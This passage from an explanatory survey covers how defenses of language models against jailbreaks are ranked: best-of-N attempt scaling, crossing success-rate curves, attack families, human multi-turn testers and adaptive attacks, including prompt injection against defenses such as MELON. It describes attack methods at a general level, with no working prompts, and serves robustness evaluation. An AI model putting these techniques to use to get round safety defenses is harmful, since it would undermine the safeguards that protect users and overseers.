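Testers have to estimate p for each request from a limited number of attempts. Putting the observed share of successful attempts into the formula underestimates the ASR at large N, because a request whose attempts all failed gets p = 0 and is counted as unbreakable at any N. If the true p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 attempts all fail.

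*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a better method, called SABER. It assumes that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, and therefore ASR@1, is α/(α + β). Near zero the density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so a smaller α puts relatively more requests close to p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives, for large N:

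ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The second term is the share of requests that are still unbroken, and ten times as many attempts multiply it by 10^(−α). With α = 0.1, 79% of the unbroken requests survive the tenfold increase, and with α = 0.5 only 32% do. A larger α therefore means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but it contradicts the formula.)

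The Beta model also produces crossings, without the all-or-nothing requests of defense A:

| Attempts | α = 0.1, β = 1 | α = 0.5, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 20 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 86% |

SABER fits α and β to the number of successes for each request. It then multiplies the measured share of requests unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α to estimate the share still unbroken after N attempts, and the rest is the predicted ASR. Across twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges, its predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%, while the true figure was 92.6%.

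The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve cases. The researchers suspect that in the other three, too many requests had a p close to 0 or 1. They also describe an extension in which a share π of the requests has p = 0, so that the ASR levels off at 1 − π. Defense A is an extreme case, with π = 0.9. But it is hard to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts with only 100 attempts, and this difference can determine how two defenses rank at 10,000. Any forecast for that many attempts therefore depends on an assumption about the requests that have not yet succeeded.

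### Reasons to expect few crossings

Much of this work builds on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack needs only ordinary access to a model and sends randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer. With 159 requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each, it reached an attack success rate of at least 50% on all eight text models in the main experiment. Sending each unaltered request once succeeded for 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

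Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

If two models have the same b, the one with the larger a has the lower ASR at every N, and their curves never cross. The team reports that b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot. Three of the models illustrate this, with the Gemini figure at 100 attempts worked out from the share of successes that came early:

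| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11–15% | 50% |

If a better defense made every request harder by the same factor, we would expect parallel curves. If p is small and falls to a tenth for every request, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same ASR, so the whole curve moves to the right without crossing the original. Hughes and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ranked requests by the number of attempts needed. The rankings for different models usually had a Spearman correlation of 0.6 to 0.8.

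The exception was a model with circuit breakers, whose correlations with the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. Circuit breakers seem to protect a different set of requests instead of making every request harder to the same degree. Two defenses that fail on different requests are more likely to switch order as attempts increase. Circuit breakers did still help, with an ASR of 52% after 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for a related Llama model without them.

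The power law may be only an approximation. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that b slowly increases with N. In this model, each request has a barrier that an attempt may or may not get over, and barrier heights follow a bell curve. The values of p are then log-normal instead of Beta. Fewer requests have a p extremely close to zero, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 altered versions of each request and extrapolated it to 10,000, and the predictions held under two judges.

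The errors of the other two methods are consistent with this. SABER's remaining errors are mostly underestimates, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final ASRs. Still, their text forecasts, which used 1,000 attempts to predict ASR at 10,000, were off by 4.4 points on average. This is accurate enough to rank GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not two models that are three points apart.

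When b drifts, curves that look parallel over the first 100 attempts can still meet later. In Biroli's model, whether curves cross depends on the spread of the barriers. This spread ranged from 0.55 to 1.89 among the four safety-trained models, which would easily allow crossings. However, Biroli adjusted the attack strength separately for each model, so the fitted curves do not show how these models would rank under the same attack.

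### Measured curves

A tester doesn't need a separate run for each number of attempts. If the tester records M attempts at a request and k of them succeed, the chance that N of them picked at random include at least one success is exactly

1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items out of M. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve up to M. Even so, few studies publish such curves for several defenses under the same attack.

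SABER highlights a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt, random text changes did worse than a model trained to write adversarial endings, but with 15 attempts they did better. This doesn't show that the order of defenses can reverse, but the study's published figures let us compare its two target models. The next table takes ASR@1 from the fitted Beta distributions and ASR@1000 from the measurements.

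| Attack | Judge | ASR@1, GPT-4.1-mini / Llama 3.1 8B | ASR@1000, GPT-4.1-mini / Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained endings | HarmBench classifier | 27% / 68% | 75% / 100% |
| Trained endings | GPT-4.1-mini | 23% / 57% | 72% / 99% |
| Random text changes | HarmBench classifier | 15% / 5% | 93% / 98% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 13% / 3% | 89% / 88% |
| Rewriting | HarmBench classifier | 20% / 10% | 100% / 99% |
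| Rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% / 6% | 98% / 93% |

The order of the two models reverses in one of the six rows, where the fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts. With the other judge, the two models end up with almost the same ASR under the same attack. In both cases, Llama starts with a much lower ASR and catches up as attempts increase. The other four rows keep their order. The ASR@1 figures are only as reliable as the fits, so the evidence of a crossing is suggestive.

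*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares defenses more directly, using 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One defense, SAGE, adds an instruction telling the model to judge the request before answering it. The other, LlamaGuard, is a separate classifier that blocks prompts it labels as harmful. On the model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts at each request, SAGE had failed on 12 requests and LlamaGuard on 10.

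A difference of two requests could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that LlamaGuard is better at 100 attempts. But SAGE's advantage had disappeared, even though LlamaGuard let through about 22 times as many attempts. The two defenses resemble A and B in the worked example. LlamaGuard's failures were concentrated on ten requests, which succeeded 44% of the time on average, while the twelve that got past SAGE succeeded less than 2% of the time.

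Zhang and colleagues point to a difference in design. With SAGE, the model writes its verdict and its answer in one piece of randomly sampled text, so every attempt gets a new verdict, and eventually one may be wrong. A separate classifier with fixed settings always gives the same verdict for the same prompt. When the team switched off random sampling in four target models, the proportional drop in broken requests was 29 to 82 points larger with SAGE than with no defense. For another self-checking defense, whose verdict came from a separate model with fixed settings, the difference ranged from −5 to 25 points. The team presents these results as a description, not as proof of the cause. It recommends screening prompts in a separate step but did not measure the extra cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

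The same study also has evidence for stable rankings. When SAGE protected four different models, their order hardly changed:

| Model with SAGE | Success per attempt | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.77% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.16% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.69% | 67% |

No pair of models reversed order, although two ended up tied. Three of these models, tested without a defense, kept their order under random text changes as their attack success rates rose from 4%, 11% and 17% per attempt to 62%, 89% and 92% after 100 attempts. So a single-attempt test ranked different models with the same defense well, but failed when the defenses worked differently.

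The largest set of defenses with published curves comes from a neighboring problem. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked a model that chooses among named options instead of writing text, and counted how often added text made it choose the attacker's option. They compared eight versions of the model and its defenses. The attacker had 34 fixed texts and could use the best of N. Five of the versions were:

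| Version | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on four attack families, plus a general input filter | 2.8% | 14.7% | 34.6% |
| Training on one attack family | 5.2% | 26.4% | 57.1% |
| General input filter | 13.3% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Aliases in place of the option names | 20.8% | 64.9% | 92.9% |
| No added defense | 23.2% | 65.3% | 87.0% |

As the number of texts rises from 1 to 34, the input filter overtakes training, and aliases go from slightly better than no added defense to slightly worse. Three of the 28 pairs among the eight versions reverse, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.79. From 1 to 10 texts, only one pair reverses, and tau is 0.93. The best version stays the same. Khan and P warn that their results may not carry over to models that write text. The attacker was also unrealistically well informed, since it always picked the text that worked best on each item. But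 it is plausible that jailbreaks follow the same pattern, in which most of the ranking stays the same and the reversals involve defenses of different kinds or with similar scores.

### What the formula assumes

Each attempt must give the attacker a new chance to succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that in an early version of their experiment they had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model with random sampling switched off. The responses differed slightly for technical reasons, but the attacker had effectively made one attempt. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, N. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in the main experiments after they fixed the problem. A low ratio can also occur without an error, when a filter blocks every attempt and returns the same refusal each time.

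The assumption also fails when an attacker uses each refusal to rewrite the prompt, because p then changes from one attempt to the next. The chance of at least one success becomes 1 minus the product of the failure probabilities of all the attempts. A defense whose refusals help the attacker can therefore fail much sooner than the first few attempts suggest. Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks, and SABER's formula does not cover them either.

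α and β describe one attack on one model with one judge and one set of requests. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with another one, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. Two defenses that swap order at 50 attempts under one attack may therefore swap much earlier, or not at all, under another. The order of attacks also depends on the budget in *Fair ASR* (2026), which ranked eight of them by average success on five models at budgets between 1 and 100 calls.

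Finally, the formula puts no limit on the number of attempts. Money is not much of an obstacle, since the 100-attempt run on GPT-4o cost Hughes and colleagues $9. But a provider can suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests, and the attacker then needs new ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which tested four models with an evolutionary search, reports that a cap on attempts makes stronger models considerably safer but does little for weaker ones. Most of the increase in ASR on OpenAI's gpt-oss models came between 10 and 50 attempts, so a cap of ten would prevent much of it, whereas attacks on the weaker models had mostly succeeded by then. If one provider enforces a cap and another doesn't, a fair comparison uses each provider's ASR at the number of attempts it actually allows.

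### Robustness curves for image classifiers

Researchers had earlier found crossing curves for image classifiers, where the budget is the size of the change an attacker may make to each picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting a classifier's error under attack across a range of sizes, instead of reporting it at a single limit.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed how much the choice of limit can matter. They compared four training methods on CIFAR-10. The figures are error rates under attack, so lower is better:

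| Training method | Limit 1/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Margin training with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin training for several kinds of change | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training goes from first place to last, although it is only one point behind third place at the largest limit. Four of the six pairs reverse between the first and last columns, giving a tau of −0.33. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two separate sets of limits, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every limit in the first set and the other is better at every limit in the second. They checked 22 robustness papers from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one limit.

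The cause is similar to that of crossing ASR curves. One classifier may label most pictures correctly under small changes but mislabel all of them under slightly larger ones, while another mislabels a few under the smallest changes and still labels the rest correctly under larger ones. Similarly, defense B blocks almost every request at first but fails on nearly all of them as attempts increase.

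But raising the limit on how much an attacker may change a picture can lower the classifier's true robust accuracy, because it gives the attacker new pictures to choose from. Searching longer among the same pictures only brings the measured accuracy closer to the true one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Under one common measure of the size of a change, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five ranks as the limit varied. At the standard limit, however, their published figures show no reversals among the 190 pairs of defenses when the search grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, and no accuracy fell by more than 0.7 points.

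More search preserves the order of defenses when the initial search has already found most of the successful attacks. The shorter search here was already strong, but Scionis and colleagues say that their attacks do not reliably evaluate defenses that hide the gradient. In the earlier case of Ensemble Diversity, increasing the search from 50 to 250 steps halved the measured accuracy.

Allowing more attempts against a language model affects rankings more like raising the limit on how much an attacker can change an image than like searching longer within that limit. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture, so a change that fools it either exists within the limit or doesn't. A language model samples its responses at random, and many requests have some small chance of success, so almost every defense may fail after enough attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues would count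 the number of attempts needed in a defense's favor, as one form of effort required of the attacker.

Scionis and colleagues use a shortcut for comparing curves that also works when the curves show success rate against number of attempts. More search can't make a defense look better, so if a new defense does worse in a short test than an old one does in a long test, the new one doesn't need a long test. The attack of Hughes and colleagues reached a 50% success rate on GPT-4o after 100 attempts and on Gemini 1.5 Pro after 10,000. Since the success rate can't fall with more attempts, GPT-4o was no more robust than Gemini 1.5 Pro at any number of attempts in between.

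## Attack family: models that resist one kind of attack and fail against another

The order of two defenses can reverse when the attacker makes more attempts of the same kind. It can also reverse at the same budget when the attacker switches to another kind of attack, because defenses block different routes to a harmful answer. A filter that reads the prompt may catch an openly harmful request, with or without a nonsense string attached, but miss one that a second model has reworded to look innocent. Safety training that acts on the model's internal state probably depends less on the prompt's wording. Each attack family tries only some of these routes, so a low ASR under one family is weak evidence of a low ASR under the others.

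Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks against five defenses on two models. For each attack, they recorded the share of its original successes that each defense prevented, so higher is better. In the table, the first figure is for Llama 3 8B and the second is for Mistral 7B.

| Attack | LlamaGuard (prompt filter) | Circuit breakers (safety training) |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by output probabilities | 100% / 99% | 90% / 90% |
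| Random text changes | 100% / 98% | 91% / 94% |
| Rewriting | 0% / 25% | 76% / 47% |
| Rewriting with a library of learned strategies | 0% / 31% | 90% / 83% |

On both models, LlamaGuard did better under the first two attacks and much worse under the last two. Another filter, which reads the model's internal state, did best or tied for best under 11 of the 13 attacks on each model, but it came last of the five defenses when the attacker translated the requests into other languages.

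In other comparisons, too, no defense was best in every case. Luo and Han cite two earlier studies, one with 19 attacks and one with nine, that reached this conclusion. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) introduces a defense that, in its developers' own tests, had the best score in 73.4% of the combinations of model and attack type. Zhang and colleagues found that SAGE and a separate classifier were each vulnerable to a different feature of the same attack.

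Some pairs of defenses still have a clear order. If defense A has a lower ASR than defense B under every attack family, A is safer however a tester weights the families, and we say that A dominates B. If each has the lower ASR under some family, the order depends on the weights, and any single score implies a choice of weights. Testing more families can make a clear order depend on the weights, but not the reverse.

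### Three families with ten steps each

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested templates, rewriting and gradient search on 200 requests from the standard HarmBench set, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. Each attack stopped at its first success or after ten responses from the target. They tested nine of their ten models against all three attack families, and the tenth only against gradient-search prompts made on a smaller model.

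The clearest disagreement is again between Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, SafeRL. The table adds the results for templates and for a second set of requests:

| Requests | Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| HarmBench | SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| JailbreakBench | Qwen3-4B | 28% | 96% | 83% |
| JailbreakBench | SafeRL | 63% | 74% | 84% |

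The extra training appears to make the model much weaker against gradient search, much stronger against rewriting and about the same against templates. Results on the second set of requests are similar, although it shares some requests with the first. Uncertainty across random seeds is at most three points, but this leaves out any variation between identically trained models, since the team had only one copy of each.

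Kendall's tau for all nine models, calculated from the published HarmBench figures, is fairly high:

| Families compared | Pairs in the same order | Reversed | Tied | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and gradient search | 33 | 3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Templates and rewriting | 31 | 3 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Rewriting and gradient search | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0.61 |

Only six pairs of models switch order in any of these comparisons, and all six include Qwen3-4B or SafeRL. Qwen3-4B ranks second under gradient search, fourth under templates and seventh under rewriting. The other seven models, which are the four training stages of Tulu 3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, keep the same order under all three families except for one tie. A tester who compared only those seven would conclude that the choice of attack family hardly matters.

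Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned to resist attacks written in ordinary language, whereas gradient search produces odd strings of tokens that SafeRL's training did not cover. This is plausible, but the gradient search may also have been too short. It starts from 20 identical placeholder tokens and replaces about one per step, so at least half remain after ten steps. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) allows a similar search up to 150 steps.

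After ten steps of gradient search, the prompt is still close to the plain request, and Qwen3-4B may refuse such requests more often than SafeRL does. The rewriting results fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B was also more robust under rewriting at small budgets, when the prompts had changed little, and SafeRL overtook it later. Under templates, which change the request at once, SafeRL was slightly ahead throughout. A longer gradient search could narrow the gap or even reverse it, so the experiment shows that the attack families rank the two models differently at ten steps, but leaves open whether they would at full strength.

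### Eleven attacks on five models

The experiments in *Fair ASR* used much larger budgets. Attacks that sample or rewrite had up to 100 calls to the target for each request, while attacks that use a fixed set of templates stopped when they had tried every template. The experiments were designed to compare eleven attacks, but the results can also be used to rank the five target models. The table shows the HarmBench results for four of the attacks, along with an average across all eleven attacks, calculated from the published figures.

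| Attack | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | 71.0% | 92.0% | 54.5% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Five cipher templates | 76.5% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Tree search with rewriting | 22.5% | 58.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Rewriting plus templates (ReNeLLM) | 97.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Average of all eleven | 38.5% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 78.4% | 81.7% |

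GPT-4o is the most robust of the five models to random text changes and the least robust to the ciphers. The two attacks put four of the ten pairs of models in the same order and six in the opposite order, for a tau of −0.2. This result is fragile, however, because tau for the same two attacks is +0.6 on JailbreakBench, where GPT-4o's ASR under the ciphers was 79%, the second lowest of the five.

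Another reversal, between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, is better supported. In all four combinations of two request sets and two rewriting models, GPT-4o's ASR was at least 13 points lower than gpt-oss-120b's under random text changes and at least 36 points higher under the tree search.

Even so, the choice of attack rarely changed which model came first. On HarmBench, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest ASR under nine of the eleven attacks, and it beat the three models other than GPT-4o under all eleven. Those were the only three of the ten model pairs whose order never changed. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. GPT-4o held every place from first to last, depending on the attack, and had a lower ASR than gpt-oss-20b under six attacks and a higher one under five.

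The differences between models almost disappeared under the strongest attack, ReNeLLM. All five models had an ASR between 97% and 99.5%, a gap of five requests out of 200. The number of calls the attack needed was slightly more informative. ReNeLLM averaged 7.1 calls per request on gpt-oss-120b and 2.5 to 3.8 on the others, and it needed the most calls on gpt-oss-120b in three of the four combinations of request set and rewriting model.

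*Fair ASR* also covers three newer models, with up to 20 calls for each of 100 requests and a different judge:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight code templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Random text changes | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| Tree search with rewriting | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| The study's own combined attack | 85% | 80% | 46% |
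| The same attack without one of its three steps | 49% | 70% | 57% |

Gemini is the most robust model, or tied for most robust, under the first three attacks and the least robust under ReNeLLM. Changing one step of an attack can also reverse the order of two models, as the last two rows show. Omitting the step made the attack weaker against GPT-5 and Gemini but stronger against Claude, so Claude went from 39 points ahead of GPT-5 to eight points behind. The service that hosted Claude blocked 40% of calls with the full attack and 15% without that step. *Fair ASR* hypothesizes that the service's filter may detect something the step adds to the prompt.

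*Jailbreak Foundry* compared 30 attacks and found equally wide ranges. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will do against a particular attack. An average describes GPT-3.5 Turbo reasonably well, because every attack succeeded against it at least half the time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that two defenses protecting the same model, Vicuna 7B, ranked in opposite order under two attacks. One attack was a genetic search, which combines and mutates sentences from a fixed pool and keeps the prompts that work best. The other was rewriting.

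| Defense | Genetic search | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model that classifies prompts and responses | 3% | 19% |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 75% | 7% |

The genetic search used 720 prompt evaluations per request, while rewriting used 24. This gap might explain why the safety instruction did so much better under rewriting, but not why the guard model did worse, since an attack with fewer evaluations should be easier to resist. The attack family therefore affected the result for at least the guard model.

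However, different defenses can fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests got past each of seven defenses and found considerable overlap. With the guard model excluded, controlling for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the association between the defenses. Some requests are easy to get answered whichever defense is in place. The attack family has a clearer effect on how many requests get through than on which ones.

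### Calls, computation and a fair comparison

If one attack family has a larger budget than another, the budget may explain a difference in their results. Matching the budgets requires a common unit, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

*Fair ASR* counts calls to the target. Every attacker without access to the weights has to make them, and providers can limit them. A tester can also count them exactly, whereas nobody outside the company knows how much computation a closed model uses. But this count leaves out the attacker's other work, which can be considerable. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM reached a 60% ASR with one call to the target per request but made about 17 calls to the attacker's own model. A simpler rewriting attack needed 13 calls to the target and only seven to the attacker's model.

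Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations instead. One pass through a model takes roughly 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. Each step of their gradient search scores 128 candidate prompts before generating one response. Gradient search therefore had the largest compute budget of the three attack families, even though it ran for far fewer steps than such a search normally does.

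Ranking the nine models by the computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% ASR, instead of by their ASR after ten steps, also changes their order within each attack family. It reverses four of the 36 pairs under templates, two under gradient search and one under rewriting. In all seven cases, the larger model moves ahead of the smaller one.

Much of this follows from model size. A model with 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much computation to run, so it appears harder to break when measured by computation, even if attacks succeed after the same number of attempts. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, which has about a fifteenth of the parameters. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger model.

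That computation matters to someone who downloads a model and attacks it on their own hardware, where no provider limits the number of calls. It matters much less to someone who attacks a hosted model, because the provider does the computing. Computation is therefore the better unit for open-weight models, and the number of calls is better for hosted ones, provided that testers also report the resources the attacker uses. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, attacks used from about 900 to 444,000 tokens.

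### Expert human conversations

Human testers are the hardest attack family to match on budget, but they find approaches that many automated attacks do not try. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human testers with six automated attacks on 240 HarmBench requests. The study came from the data company Scale AI, and its models are now old, but few other studies compare the same defenses under both automated and expert human attack.

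The testers were experienced, worked through a chat window and could not see inside the model. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried the same request independently. The six automated attacks used default settings and a single prompt instead of a conversation, although two of them had access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues counted a request as broken by the automated attacks if any of the six succeeded.

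All four defenses were applied to versions of Llama 3 8B. RR is the published version of circuit breakers, and CYGNET is a proprietary model that uses the same idea. LAT trains the model to behave safely while something disturbs its internal state. DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

| Defense | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
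| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (from its developers' paper) | 70.4% |

RR, LAT and DERTA ranked in the same order under the automated attacks and the human testers, which would happen by chance one time in six. The automated result is strong evidence that DERTA is weaker than the other two, and the human testers confirmed it. But the automated test was too weak to distinguish RR from LAT. They differed by 1.7 points, or four requests, and LAT did better under three of the individual attacks, RR did better under two, and they tied under one. The human testers found that the two defenses were quite different, succeeding on 57 more requests against LAT than against RR.

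CYGNET had the lowest ASR of the four under automated attacks, but the second lowest under human attacks, behind RR. Li and colleagues warn against comparing CYGNET's two figures because they did not run the automated attacks on it themselves, and its developers may have used a different system prompt. The ASRs of RR and CYGNET under human attacks are more comparable, since both came from the same procedure. CYGNET's automated ASR of 0% is also the lowest possible, so it cannot show how far ahead CYGNET was.

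The study does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the human testers also had far more time per request than a default automated run takes. Still, about 92% of their successes on these requests took more than one turn. Their comments also support the idea that different tactics work against different defenses. One tester relied heavily on one tactic against CYGNET, found LAT almost immune to it, and then found another that worked well on LAT.

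Ranking the defenses by the average time a successful attack took gives yet another order: 17.3 minutes for LAT, 16.5 for CYGNET, 13.9 for RR and 12.6 for DERTA. LAT looks the hardest to break by this measure, although the testers' attacks succeeded on many more requests against LAT than against RR. The averages leave out requests on which no attack succeeded, so they make RR look easier to break than it was.

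### Average or worst case

A single ranking has to combine results from different attack families, and the order can depend on how they are combined. In the HarmBench tests of Ehghaghi and colleagues, the plain model Qwen3-4B has an average ASR of 73.3% across the three families, and the safety-trained SafeRL has 75.0%. The highest ASR under any one family is 98% for Qwen3-4B and 83% for SafeRL. Qwen3-4B is therefore slightly better on average, but SafeRL is clearly better in the worst case.

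Weights matter just as much. If a tester gives gradient search a weight of w and rewriting 1 − w, the scores are

SafeRL: 67w + 75(1 − w)

Qwen3-4B: 36w + 98(1 − w)

SafeRL has the lower score when w is less than 23/54 (about 43%). If attackers can reach a model only through a provider, they cannot run gradient search on it directly, so a tester might reasonably give gradient search a weight much lower than 43%. For a model that anyone can download, the weight should probably be higher.

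A plain average hides these choices in the selection of attacks. If six of the ten attacks in a benchmark are kinds of rewriting, rewriting gets 60% of the weight, even if no one intended it. *AlcaTRAz* similarly argues that overall success rates reflect both the quality of a defense and the composition of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues address this by sorting attacks by mechanism and reporting results for each. They do not claim to cover every known type of attack, so their selection still affects the overall figure.

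Xu and colleagues tested ten models against 13 attacks, and their results show how much a model's robustness can depend on the attack method. The table lists the four most robust models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Highest ASR without ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% (1) | 68.5% (2) | 53.0% (2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% (2) | 79.5% (4) | 42.5% (1) |
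| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% (3) | 64.0% (1) | 64.0% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% (4) | 73.0% (3) | 73.0% (4) |

The average and worst-case rankings both put the same four models ahead of the other six, but they order the models within each group differently. Tau between the two rankings of all ten models is only 0.36. Many of the reversals are among the bottom six, whose highest ASRs are all between 91% and 99%, so small differences determine their worst-case order.

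A single attack can also change the worst-case ranking. Without ReNeLLM, Claude moves from fourth place to first. Averages are less sensitive, but one attack can still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Claude's and Gemini's averages are 0.4 points apart. Leaving out ReNeLLM puts Claude almost five points ahead, and leaving out a different template-based attack puts Gemini ahead by the same amount.

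Scoring models by their worst case makes sense if attackers can find and use the method that works on a given model, as they can once somebody publishes a jailbreak. But worst-case scores tend to cluster near the maximum. In the HarmBench results of *Fair ASR*, the five models' average ASRs span 43 points, while their highest ASRs span 2.5. An average preserves more of the differences between models, but it represents an attacker who picks a method without knowing the target, which an expert is unlikely to do.

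Testers can also count a request as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it, as Li and colleagues did. This gives a higher success rate than the strongest single attack when different attacks break different requests. No automated attack broke more than 35.0% of requests against DERTA, but the six together broke 68.3%. Against RR, the rate rose only from 5.4% for the strongest attack to 8.3% for all six. This method comes closest to an attacker who tries everything, but it also uses the budgets of all six attacks. Testers who add more families should therefore report the combined budget or divide a fixed budget among them. Otherwise a defense tested against ten families will look worse than one tested against three, even if both are equally robust.

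## Attacks designed for the defense: what adaptive testing does to a ranking

The comparisons of attack families mostly ran the same attacks against every model or defense. An attacker targeting one defense can do better by studying how it works and responds, then building an attack for it. If tailoring the attack helps much more against some defenses than others, a ranking based on ready-made attacks will put the defenses in the wrong order.

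### Degrees of adaptation

Attackers can adapt to a defense to different degrees:

- In a static test, nothing changes when a prompt fails.
- A generic attack run as published searches for a working prompt and may react to refusals, but nobody changes its method or settings to suit the defense.
- A tuned attack uses feedback from the defense itself, such as the score a filter gives each prompt, to guide the search.
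- An attacker who knows the design has read how the defense works and can look for prompts that exploit it.

Security researchers usually assume the last of these. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for applying this principle to AI. Secrecy stops protecting a system once its design leaks, and testing against the best-informed attacker gives the most accurate estimate of a defense's robustness.

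Most of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an AI agent will read and follow them. ASR here is the share of cases in which the agent performs the attacker's task.

The defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. Nasr and colleagues reached an ASR of 76% against it on a Llama 3.3 model with a search that used no information about this design. Adding full knowledge of MELON's paper and code raised the ASR to 95%.

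More information doesn't always help, though. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a search given only whether each attempt had worked reached a 28.0% success rate against a filter called PIGuard. Adding the filter's internal scores and the reason for each failure lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the search optimized for passing the filter and produced text that no longer influenced the agent. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the worst case can't have improved, and the lower rate reflects a less effective search.

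### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses from four groups. They tested whether two of them, RPO and circuit breakers, stop harmful answers, and tested the other ten against prompt injection.

- Prompting: Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimized safety prompt.
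- Training: circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor check text for signs of an attack.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

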